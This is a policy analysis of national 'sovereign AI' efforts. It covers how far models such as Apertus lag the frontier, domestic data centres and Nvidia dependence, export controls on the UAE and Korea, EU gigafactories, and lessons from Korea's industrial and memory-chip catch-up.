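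The Swiss team's data rules probably also lowered Apertus's performance. The team trained the model only on public data that it could disclose and use in line with copyright. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has built on Apertus, told Ibrahim that giving up data like this affects performance. But openness can't account for the whole gap. Olmo 3, an American model with 32 billion weights, also comes with its training data and code. In tsamardzic's comparison of technical reports, its reasoning version scored 86 on MMLU, an older exam that covers many subjects, against 65 for the larger Apertus. The reasoning version has an advantage on such a test because it works through the problem before answering, which the first Apertus did not do.

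Apertus 1.5 narrows some of these gaps. The developers pretrained the first version further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the large model and 4 trillion for the small one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new version can read images and take in four times as much text at once. By the same rule of thumb, though, the large model received only about 13 per cent more computing, while frontier developers increased theirs about fourfold over the same period. There is little independent evidence. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index used to compare the Korean models, lists no current score for the original large model. Ibrahim reports that Artificialy finds the new version better at translation, vision and reasoning but still behind other open-weight models at tasks in which a model carries out several steps on its own. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

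Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", says Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, according to the national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026). Another reason to build it, according to SATW, is that few students anywhere get to work on a modern model during their studies. A two-year lag matters less if the main product is trained people and enough of them stay in the country.

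### Europe, India and the Emirates

EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion weights, scored 70 on MMLU, slightly better than Apertus, which is more than three times its size. EuroLLM's developers measured Apertus at 68 and a successor of Olmo 3 at 80, so the gap remains even when the same team reports all three scores. MMLU reveals little about the frontier because it has long been too easy for leading models, but these scores show that the Swiss result was not a one-off.

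CNAS finds that all the from-scratch national models in its index lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. India's government-supported Sarvam follows what Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a strategy of relevance in use, rather than trying to match the frontier. Its developers trained it on Indian languages, and Indian organisations use it in health and education. A score on an English-language index would therefore be a poor measure of its success, though it would still indicate how well Sarvam can reason or write code for an Indian ministry.

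The United Arab Emirates, which produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, is some evidence that money is not the main obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, enough to pay for many frontier training runs. Most of this presumably went into data centres and shares in companies, not into Falcon. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

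### Compared with a downloaded model

A government could instead download the best open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that even the open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed by a year or less in 2025. A government that insists on a model like Apertus for general work therefore gives up roughly 20 months of progress compared with a free alternative.

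A country that trains its own model gains the ability to make another, which would help if foreign developers stopped publishing weights. If they stopped tomorrow, a model downloaded today would start four months behind the frontier and fall a further year behind every year. A national programme that starts two years behind, on a constant budget, would fall only four to five and a half months further behind each year on the middle and lower estimates of progress. The download would be better at first, but the national programme would overtake it after about two and a half to three years. This assumes that nobody improves the downloaded model by fine-tuning it and that national developers could still learn new methods from abroad, which is doubtful if publication has stopped.

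### Translation in Ticino

The canton of Ticino shows how a lagging model can be useful. Its administration works in Italian and translates many documents to and from German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Staff may use online services such as DeepL but must remove private details by hand where necessary. The migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, has the most to gain from a tool that keeps these documents inside the canton.

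Artificialy built that tool from the smaller Apertus, with 8 billion weights. It fine-tuned the model in stages on increasingly selective translation data, and finished with texts that people had translated by hand and with human feedback. The canton runs it on chips in its own data centre, and planned a first trial with about 100 employees. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the company's test results:

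| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94% |

Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus did slightly worse than Llama Scout. Fine-tuning added four points and put it ahead. The results are therefore better evidence for fine-tuning a model than for training one from scratch. The differences are small, though, and the tests are the supplier's own.

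In-house translation was possible before Apertus, because Artificialy's tool had run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Nobody could have switched Mixtral off from abroad either. The change gave the canton a model whose training data anyone can inspect. Rudi Belotti of the canton's computing centre told EPFL that this was an important reason for choosing Apertus. Belotti said that a public administration should use software whose developers had respected copyright. This is a reasonable ground, but it concerns ethics and accountability more than dependence.

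The canton now uses Apertus in production, and the Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne is piloting it, according to an interview published by ti&m.

### Which tasks can wait for the frontier

Translation suits an older model because the standard is fairly stable. A letter from the migration office has to be translated accurately and clearly, and that doesn't get harder when an American lab releases a new model. Once a national model is good enough for such a task, its distance from the frontier no longer matters much. The same is probably true of summarising routine correspondence, transcription and sorting incoming documents. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. But he was speaking of cheaper models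 in general, many of which are much newer than a national model two years behind the frontier.

Some tasks that look easy still require a highly capable model. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But the model still trailed commercial ones on Liip's top priority, which is that sources support every part of an answer. Liip told Ibrahim that it hasn't used Apertus in client projects. One inaccurate answer, about Zurich's population, was partly due to the search software, which had failed to pick the latest source.

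A lag matters most when an opponent can use a better model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre measured how far AI models could get through a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from 18 months earlier. A defender that tested its network with a model of Apertus's age while attackers used a current one would be at roughly that disadvantage.

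Even a model much closer to the frontier in general can be far behind it in carrying out cyber attacks. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which rivalled leading closed models on some general benchmarks. The most capable closed models could use about 20 of 41 recent flaws in browser software to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 could use none. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might have got less out of them.

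Woodward and Rogoyski think that defensive tasks such as sorting through security logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code do not need a frontier model. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an organisation can fix with modest tools. A lagging national model could therefore do much of a security team's daily work, but it would be a poor choice for finding unknown flaws before an attacker does.

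In advanced software work, small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it will finish only 5 per cent of the time. Real models catch some of their errors, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they help explain why Apertus can be useful for translation and still fall short as an agent.

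Even frontier models are not good enough for some of this work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Each new generation may therefore make more of this work possible, and a country that limits its programmers to a two-year-old model will get those gains two years late. Rather than wait, its companies will probably buy a frontier lab's service or download a newer open-weight model, whatever model the government has trained.

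## Does building data centres at home reduce reliance on foreign firms?

A government can own the machines that run a competitive model even if it can't train one. Most new programmes in the CNAS index aim to own such machines.

### What moves and what stays foreign

A domestic data centre moves computing into the country, so case files and health records stay there and the country's courts and police have authority over the building. It may also change who runs the machines. If a domestic company holds the administrators' accounts, no foreign company can end the service with a few commands.

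The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever those companies store it. Building a data centre at home therefore does not put its data beyond the reach of US authorities if an American company runs the centre, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi.

Keeping everything in one country also creates a physical risk. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that services from them were still disrupted in September. According to the consultancy HFS Research, some customers of Amazon's Bahrain site couldn't move their work elsewhere when a strike hit it that month, because rules on where data must stay had tied them to the site.

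A national data centre still needs chips, spare parts and the software that drives them. Nearly every country has to get these from abroad, with the exporting government's permission. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

If such a country lost its supply of chips, the damage would come slowly. If 5 per cent of the chips in a cluster failed each year and were not replaced, 86 per cent would still work after three years. The 5 per cent rate is an assumption, and a heavily used cluster might lose more. Over the same three years, frontier developers would increase the computing power used for their leading models 125-fold if growth continued at its present rate. The country would keep most of its existing services but could add very little.

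### How Nvidia's software ties customers in

AI software usually uses Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's programming platform. Engineers write the heaviest calculations as short routines called kernels, tuned to the memory and layout of a particular chip, and Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made ones. A rival's chip can't run these kernels without changes. AMD, the main alternative, has tools that translate much of the code, but engineers must then retune whatever runs slowly and test the whole system again. In a large cluster, they may also have to replace Nvidia's networking equipment, which lets thousands of chips work on one job.

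Much of the cost of moving software off Nvidia chips is the same whether a country has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. If the switch takes 30 engineers working for a year, at $300,000 each, it costs $9 million, more than twice the University of Cape Town's whole computing grant. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so $9 million is at most 0.3 per cent of its price, and a 1 per cent discount from AMD would more than cover it. Software therefore ties small programmes to Nvidia more tightly than it ties large ones. A large buyer that stays with Nvidia is more likely to do so because no rival can deliver enough chips of the same quality.

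How hard it is to move away from CUDA also depends on the task. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, which shows that a company with enough engineers can do without CUDA even for the hardest work. A ministry that only wants to run an existing open-weight model is less locked in than a national laboratory that wants to train a new one, because running a model uses fewer kernels and other people have often already done the conversion.

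### What American companies sell as sovereignty

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the main "sovereign AI" products of five American companies. They found Nvidia "AI factories" in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. An AI factory is a complete computing centre built to a standard design, with chips, networking and software. Some take as little as 90 days to install. The local partner is often a telecoms company, like Telconet in Ecuador, which uses an AI factory for applications such as urban safety. Nvidia also offers its open-weight Nemotron models and the software to adapt them, so one company can supply nearly everything except the electricity.

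Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds, which come in three grades:

1. **The American company runs the cloud, with extra controls.** Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it can't read their stored data. But the keys don't stop Microsoft from switching off the service, or the US government from ordering it to. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which amounts to admitting that such an order could come. When the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, Microsoft could not guarantee the court continued service, according to HFS Research.
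2. **A local company runs the cloud on American technology.** In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, uses Microsoft's. This gives more legal protection, though the operator presumably still needs updates from the United States. Amazon's European version is a hybrid. Staff who live in the EU run it, but Amazon owns all of it, so the protection is weaker.
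3. **The cloud is disconnected from the supplier's network.** Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers. It should keep working if the supplier cuts them off, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is.

About half of the 18 initiatives in OpenAI for Countries involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six are only about education. Iceland contributed language data in return for access instead of paying for a data centre. OpenAI may store data in a partner country, but it keeps the model. OpenAI pairs "sovereign compute" with foundation models and model management in its proposal for a US export scheme, quoted in Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports*. Under that definition, a country can be sovereign even if it can't run a model unless OpenAI manages it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*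 (2026) warns that companies that sell sovereignty get to define it.

The next table applies the tests of dependence to these offers. The entries are judgements based on how each product works.

| Offer | Who can stop the service at once | What the country keeps if the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI factory | The local operator | Working machines and any downloaded models |
| Cloud run by an American company | The American company | Its data, if it has copies elsewhere |
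| American technology, local operator | Mainly the local operator | A running service that ages without updates |
| Disconnected cloud | The local operator, if the separation is complete | A running service that ages without updates |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | Its data, and any data centre that local partners own |

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence more often than not, and may sometimes entrench it. That is true, but no country eliminates dependence. An AI factory replaces a service that a foreign company could end in a day with one that would decline over years. This greatly reduces exposure, even though the chips are still American. A cloud that Microsoft runs with extra controls protects data well but does little to reduce the risk of the service being withdrawn. OpenAI's scheme may increase the loss from a withdrawal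 by bringing a closed model into schools and ministries.

The Stanford review relies on company announcements and product descriptions. It includes no case of a customer trying to leave, so it doesn't show how costly leaving is in practice. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all funded the institute that published it, but its main finding contradicts their advertising, so bias in their favour is unlikely on this point.

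### Why Nvidia wants many national buyers

Nvidia has a commercial reason to help countries rely less on frontier labs. Kan and colleagues argue that selling the output of frontier models is the most profitable use of a new chip, so Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid almost everyone else for new capacity. If this continues, Nvidia could end up with only two major customers, or seven counting SpaceX and the big cloud companies. All seven except SpaceX are trying to build their own chips. National programmes would spread Nvidia's sales over many buyers, few of which could design a competing chip.

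Open-weight models help Nvidia for a similar reason. People use chips and models together, so cheaper models raise demand for chips. Google gave away the Android phone system because more phones meant more searches and more advertising. In the same way, Nvidia can give away its Nemotron models and earn money on the chips. A ministry that runs Nemotron on its own machines pays Nvidia but no frontier lab. While chips are scarce, the ministry's purchase also leaves fewer for the labs or raises the price they pay. A national programme can therefore weaken frontier labs while strengthening Nvidia.

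Domestic data centres have probably had little effect on the labs so far. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, while Anthropic alone was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The labs also lose nothing when a government leases its new data centre to one of them.

Nvidia needs national buyers as a group, but not any particular one. If the 25 countries with AI factories accounted for all of its revenue from national buyers, the average country would provide about half a per cent of Nvidia's total revenue. A customer that small has little influence over prices or who gets the newest chips first.

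### The Emirates' campus and its American conditions

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus near Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with partners including Nvidia. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start in 2026.

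The chips need US government approval. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000.

In July 2026 the department replaced case-by-case licences in the Emirates with a list of approved buyers. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can import advanced AI chips without a licence:

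- Emirati government agencies can, with no expiry date. This doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must have become American companies or apply again.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can, along with their subsidiaries and with no expiry date.

All other companies in the Emirates still need a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what it means to become an American company. If G42, the national champion, doesn't become one and loses its approval, it will have to wait for permission to expand in the Emirates, while eight foreign companies will be able to expand there freely. If it does become one, its data centres will belong to a company that is in some sense American.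 The government could still buy chips through its own agencies, but it would then have to run large data centres itself.

The new system makes supply more predictable. Officials no longer have to argue over every shipment to G42, a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. But the department issued the rule without public consultation, with immediate effect, and could presumably tighten it just as fast. Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked the approval of G42, citing reports that sensitive technology could reach China. Some members of Congress also want to add chip controls to this year's defence bill, and Hancock reports that turmoil in Nvidia's leadership in November gave them new arguments. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of the bargain,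 which makes a Chinese supplier a weaker fallback.

The war has also changed the plan. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan, citing a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, writes that the Emirates now intend to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some perhaps underground.

The Emirates are meanwhile using more of OpenAI's products. In early November OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, for uses ranging from government permits to the investments of the state fund Mubadala (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds from the region were also discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

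Without the campus, the Emirates would probably have been a large but ordinary customer of American cloud companies. They now have more bargaining power because American companies want their money and electricity. But decisions in Washington affect their chips, some of their operators and the models in their offices, all at once. This is closer to entrenching their dependence than shifting it, although Abu Dhabi chose this arrangement and may benefit from it.

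### Europe's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Union opened bidding for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU hopes for more than €10 billion from public funds, including member states' contributions, and €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion was firm when bidding opened (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026).

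Earlier plans were for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. If the seven sites are that size, they would cost $21 billion to $35 billion in total, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips, so €30 billion is a realistic budget. The public money alone would pay for perhaps three. Together, the seven sites would have about 700,000 chips and draw around 1 gigawatt. SpaceX's AI company already has about 550,000 chips at one American site, Colossus 2, and aims for a million.

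European industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as American, but this raises the total cost of a data centre by much less, because most of that cost is hardware. For a $4 billion site that lasts five years and draws a constant 150 megawatts, the hardware costs $800 million a year. Power costs about $105 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $210 million at twice that price. The European site therefore costs about 12 per cent more a year, before staff and maintenance. That could put off companies that train models constantly, but probably not a ministry that wants a European operator.

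Europe has a big advantage over the Emirates because European consortia will lead the projects and the United States attaches no comparable list of approved buyers. But this advantage depends on current American policy. According to the Federal Register text, US rules already require a licence for the most advanced AI chips worldwide, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries. Buyers in France or Germany don't need a licence because Washington chooses not to apply the rule to them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a plan that gave 18 close allies preferential access and capped imports for most other countries. The Trump administration dropped the plan before its main parts took effect.

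A European company that now rents from an American cloud would become less dependent on foreign firms by switching to a gigafactory. It would then rely only on Nvidia, and losing Nvidia's supply would take longer to affect it. The gain depends on whether such companies switch. A gigafactory that mostly serves researchers who already use public supercomputers would add capacity without replacing any American service.

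### Korea's 8.4 gigawatts

South Korea's plan is much larger than the EU's. Kan and colleagues put it at $919 billion for 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. In the first phase, SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. Kan and colleagues have found three active sites with a combined 4.4 gigawatts. SK's first site, at Ulsan, should open in 2027, and SK expects a standard 1-gigawatt centre to cost about 70 trillion won, according to BTW Media. At that price, 8.4 gigawatts would cost 588 trillion won, close to the 550 trillion won that Foley & Lardner's *Seoul Bets Big* gives for the period through 2029. Most of this is private money. The state's first purchase was far smaller. It spent 1.4 trillion won on 13,000 chips, which three Korean companies operate, according to Digital Today's *Sovereign AI drives second boom in semiconductor market*.

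Korean companies will own and run the buildings, but they rely heavily on Nvidia for the chips. SK has committed to 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin-generation chips and Naver to 200 megawatts. Martin's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, published on Nvidia's website, announced an earlier deal for 260,000 chips for the government and four industrial groups.

Korea has leverage that most buyers lack, because Nvidia needs its memory chips. SK Hynix, an affiliate of the group building most of the data centres, is one of Nvidia's most important suppliers. This makes a cut-off less likely, since it would hurt both sides. But Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably secured favourable terms on memory for 2027. If so, SK Hynix's shareholders are paying for part of Korea's access to chips.

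Kan and colleagues expect Korean companies to sell much of the new capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. The first phase, at 8.4 gigawatts, is far larger than national models need. Motif, the start-up with the best-scoring model in the government's contest, had chips that drew less than 2 megawatts, under one four-thousandth of that. Renting to American labs would make Korea a supplier to the companies it depends on, and the labs would find it hard to leave a country that hosted a large part of their computing. But Korean companies would have to borrow against the labs' rent, and Korean ministries could use the machines in an emergency only if the leases allowed it. A right to take back even 1 per cent of the capacity at short notice would give the state 84 megawatts, over 40 times what Motif had.

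### When OpenAI shelved Stargate UK

OpenAI, one of Britain's American partners, shelved its Stargate UK project in 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues call the decision unilateral and a sharp blow to Britain's plans for sovereign AI. OpenAI also stepped back from large projects in Norway and the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that it was losing interest in the data-centre part of its scheme, or wanted to show financial discipline before selling shares to the public.

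No British service stopped working, so the immediate loss was much smaller than in June 2026, when users lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. But Britain lost time, and perhaps the chance to find other partners. A company can withdraw in this way because the project no longer makes sense to it, without a government order or a political quarrel. A country can protect itself by owning the site, the grid connection and the planning permission, so that another tenant can take over. A contract that makes the partner pay for leaving early would also help.

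### Running open-weight models on domestic machines

A country with its own data centres can run any developer's open-weight models and switch between them without rebuilding anything. This gives defenders of national data centres a good reply to the charge that these centres only replace one American supplier with another.

Running a model at home on a small scale is cheap. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes. That is about all the memory in a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, so one working copy needs at least two such servers, or 16 chips. Renting them for one round of the Korean government's contest would cost about $500,000 at the price the government pays. Serving a whole civil service takes many copies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure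 for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

This supports building some domestic capacity, but it's a weak argument for building gigawatts of it. Nor does it always require a state programme, since an agency could rent 16 chips from a private local company. A state programme is most useful where no such company exists, or where the government needs a guarantee that its own work will get priority in a crisis.

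### How far local chips have come

FuriosaAI and Rebellions, two Korean start-ups, design chips for running AI models. LG AI Research adopted FuriosaAI's chips in 2025 after testing them with its EXAONE models, and Upstage has also run its model on them. Korean models therefore already work on Korean-designed chips. But Kan and colleagues judge that both companies trail Nvidia and AMD in the number of chips in use, the maturity of their software and how easily customers can buy them. Neither company sells a substitute for the large Nvidia clusters that train leading models.

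Designing chips locally doesn't end reliance on foreign suppliers either. TSMC in Taiwan makes FuriosaAI's current chip, while Rebellions uses Samsung's factories in Korea. Elsewhere, the French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, Japan is funding advanced chip factories through Rapidus, and Mastiska is developing chips in the United Arab Emirates. None of these efforts has yet produced a replacement for Nvidia's chips.

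The most realistic use for local chips in the next few years is running finished models for public services, where switching from Nvidia's CUDA software is easiest and a slower chip is often good enough. The Korean chipmakers FuriosaAI and Rebellions need large orders to improve their software, and the Korean state could provide them. But most of the state's money for the new frontier project is currently set to go to Nvidia.

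## Which earlier attempts at industrial catch-up worked, and why?

Long before AI, governments paid to catch up with foreign producers in steel, ships, computers, memory chips, airliners and navigation satellites. Most of these attempts are now old enough to judge.

### The infant-industry argument

A new producer usually starts with higher costs than an established one, partly because it has less experience. If costs fall far enough with experience, a country may gain by supporting a young industry until it can compete unaided. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton argued for such support in the United States in 1791.

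The support pays off only if the industry eventually survives without it, the later gains exceed the cost plus interest, and the country would not have made those gains anyway.

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year for five years, and the industry then benefits the country for 20 years. At 5 per cent interest, the benefit has to be at least $44 million a year to cover the cost. If the industry needs ten years of support, the figure rises to $101 million. If there was an even chance that the industry would have developed without help, only half of the benefit counts as a return on the spending, so both figures double.

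Private investors may not lend a company the money to cover its early losses, even if it expects to profit from experience. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews the reasons. Rivals may copy what the company learns. Its product may depend on another that nobody makes yet, so neither producer dares to go first. It may need a port or specially trained workers that only the state will provide. Companies that buy a foreign input also usually ignore the benefit to everyone else of a safer supply. This last reason can justify a national producer that never becomes the cheapest.

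### Why success stories prove little

Few people remember the infant industries that failed, compared with successes like Samsung and Airbus. A success also doesn't show that state support caused it, because a poor country that educates its people and trades with the world may well move into steel and electronics without that support.

Economists therefore compared many industries at once. Early studies generally found that the industries with the most support performed worst, even in Japan and South Korea, and their authors inferred that the policies had been useless or harmful. Juhász and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. In their model, an industry's growth is

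g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − c(s)

Here A is the growth the industry could reach if nothing held it back, θ is the size of the market failure that does hold it back (between 0 and 1), s is the share of that failure that a subsidy removes, and c(s) is the cost of the subsidy, which rises ever more steeply. Take A = 10 per cent and c = 5s² percentage points. The best possible subsidy is then s = θ, and two industries might look like this:

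| | Mild market failure (θ = 0.2) | Severe market failure (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best subsidy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth without it | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Growth with it | 8.2% | 5.8% |

The industry with the larger subsidy grows more slowly, even though it benefits far more from its subsidy. Comparing only subsidies and final growth rates would therefore misleadingly suggest that subsidies do harm. A corrupt government that overpaid its friends would produce the same pattern, so the correlation isn't evidence of whether a policy was good or bad.

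Natural experiments give better evidence, but they answer narrower questions. Juhász and colleagues describe one that involved no industrial policy. Between 1806 and 1813, Napoleon's blockade of Britain protected some French regions more than others from British cotton yarn. The better protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept the industry after the blockade ended. In a second study, North American shipyards that faced less British competition switched from wooden to metal ships, but there is little sign that they became competitive abroad. Temporary protection can therefore start an industry without making it internationally competitive.

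### Korea's heavy industry drive

South Korea began its drive into heavy industry in January 1973 for military reasons. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. The government picked six sectors that could supply one: steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders were sceptical, and in 1969 the World Bank had blocked an early steel mill, arguing that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel.

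The main instrument was cheap credit. Subsidised loans made up half of all domestic credit, at interest rates about 5 percentage points below the benchmark. The subsidy was therefore worth roughly 2.5 won a year for every 100 won of domestic credit, though not all of it went to heavy industry. Companies in the six sectors also got tax breaks and could import inputs with little or no duty. The programme ended after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979.

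*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compares the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing between 1967 and 1986. The two groups had developed in parallel before 1973, so Lane treats the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the drive. In Lane's preferred estimates, output grew 128 per cent more in the targeted industries than in the others and output per worker 17 per cent more, while their relative prices fell by about 10 per cent. With less detailed data that start earlier, the estimated difference in output growth is about 77 per cent.

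Exports took longer. A common test of comparative advantage is whether a product makes up a larger share of a country's exports than of the world's. The drive raised the chance that a targeted product passed this test by about 11 percentage points, but much of the gain came after 1979, so an evaluation at the end of the programme would have missed it. To check whether heavy industry was simply growing everywhere, Lane compared Korea with countries at a similar level of development and found that it was still 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in these products.

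Several economists doubt that the policy caused Korea's growth. Howard Pack and Marcus Noland, whom Lane discusses, argue that the main historical cases show no clear link between targeting and growth, and that Korea didn't choose industries with strong ties to the rest of the economy. Jungho Yoo argued in 1990 that the drive may have hurt Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies. Lane partly answers these critics, finding that industries which bought a lot from the targeted sectors also expanded faster and later exported more, although the targeted sectors' own suppliers gained little.

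The critics' main point survives, however. Lane measures how far the targeted industries pulled ahead of the others, which is different from how much Korea gained. Investment in the other industries didn't fall, but it might have risen faster if they had received the cheap credit. Lane leaves the cost of the drive and its effect on the whole economy to later work. The productivity results are also modest. Once all inputs are taken into account, targeted plants in the 1980s were between 0 and 6 per cent more productive than other plants. The study is strong evidence that the policy changed what Korea made, and much weaker evidence that it made Korea richer. (Lane is also an author of the 2024 review, so its favourable view of the Korean case isn't independent support.)

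The drive relied heavily on foreign inputs. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions*, Lane's own summary of the research, attributes part of the growth to imported inputs. Korea's first large steelworks, at Pohang, used Japanese technology and money, and Hyundai built its first big tankers to a Scottish design. Korea came to need less foreign steel and fewer foreign ships, but for some years it needed more foreign machinery and know-how.

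### Korean memory chips on licensed designs

Samsung entered the market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, in 1983. It licensed a design from the American company Micron and production methods from Sharp of Japan, and it hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. The state provided cheap credit and, from 1986, much of the money for a joint research project with Samsung and its two Korean rivals. Samsung's other businesses covered heavy losses when prices collapsed in 1985. Samsung's first DRAM came out about four years after the market leaders' equivalent chip, but by 1993 Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world.

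Memory chips are also a well-studied case of learning by doing. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90 per cent of output can be faulty, and with practice that share can fall below 10 per cent. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly shipment data from 32 companies across seven generations of chip, from 1974 to 1992, and found that costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time accumulated experience doubled. At that rate, an entrant whose costs are twice the leader's would need about three doublings to match the leader's current costs, and more if the leader's costs kept falling.

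Other findings cut against national subsidies:

- A company learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that another company made.
- What it did learn from others came as readily from foreign companies as from domestic ones, so a country that subsidises its own producers also helps their foreign rivals.
- Experience with one generation of chip helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. As a generation lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from support might be short-lived.

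The 20 per cent figure is an average. When Irwin and Klenow allow for a general time trend, their estimates for single generations range from 1 to 32 per cent.

Korean companies have led the memory market since the 1990s. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction of short-lived gains, because newcomers also benefit when experience carries over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. Seven companies entered the market with the 64K generation, Samsung's first, and five left. Only four of the 32 companies made all seven generations. Samsung's lasting advantage probably came more from its willingness to pay for the next factory during a slump than from experience with any particular chip.

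Korean chipmakers were also lucky. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement under which Japanese companies cut their output, which left room for Korean producers just when they needed it. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of chip the agreement had about the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in the Japanese companies' costs.

Korean chipmakers continued to depend on foreign patents and suppliers after they licensed technology. Texas Instruments sued Samsung over memory patents in 1986 and obtained royalties. Korean chip factories still use Japanese, American and Dutch equipment. By 2019 Korea led the world in memory chips, but it relied on foreign chemical suppliers that were little known outside the industry. In July of that year, during a political quarrel, Japan tightened its controls on exports to Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. Korea bought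 nearly all its supply of two of them from Japan. The factories kept running on stocks and on the shipments that Japan approved, and Korea began to pay for local production.

### Japan's IBM-compatible mainframes

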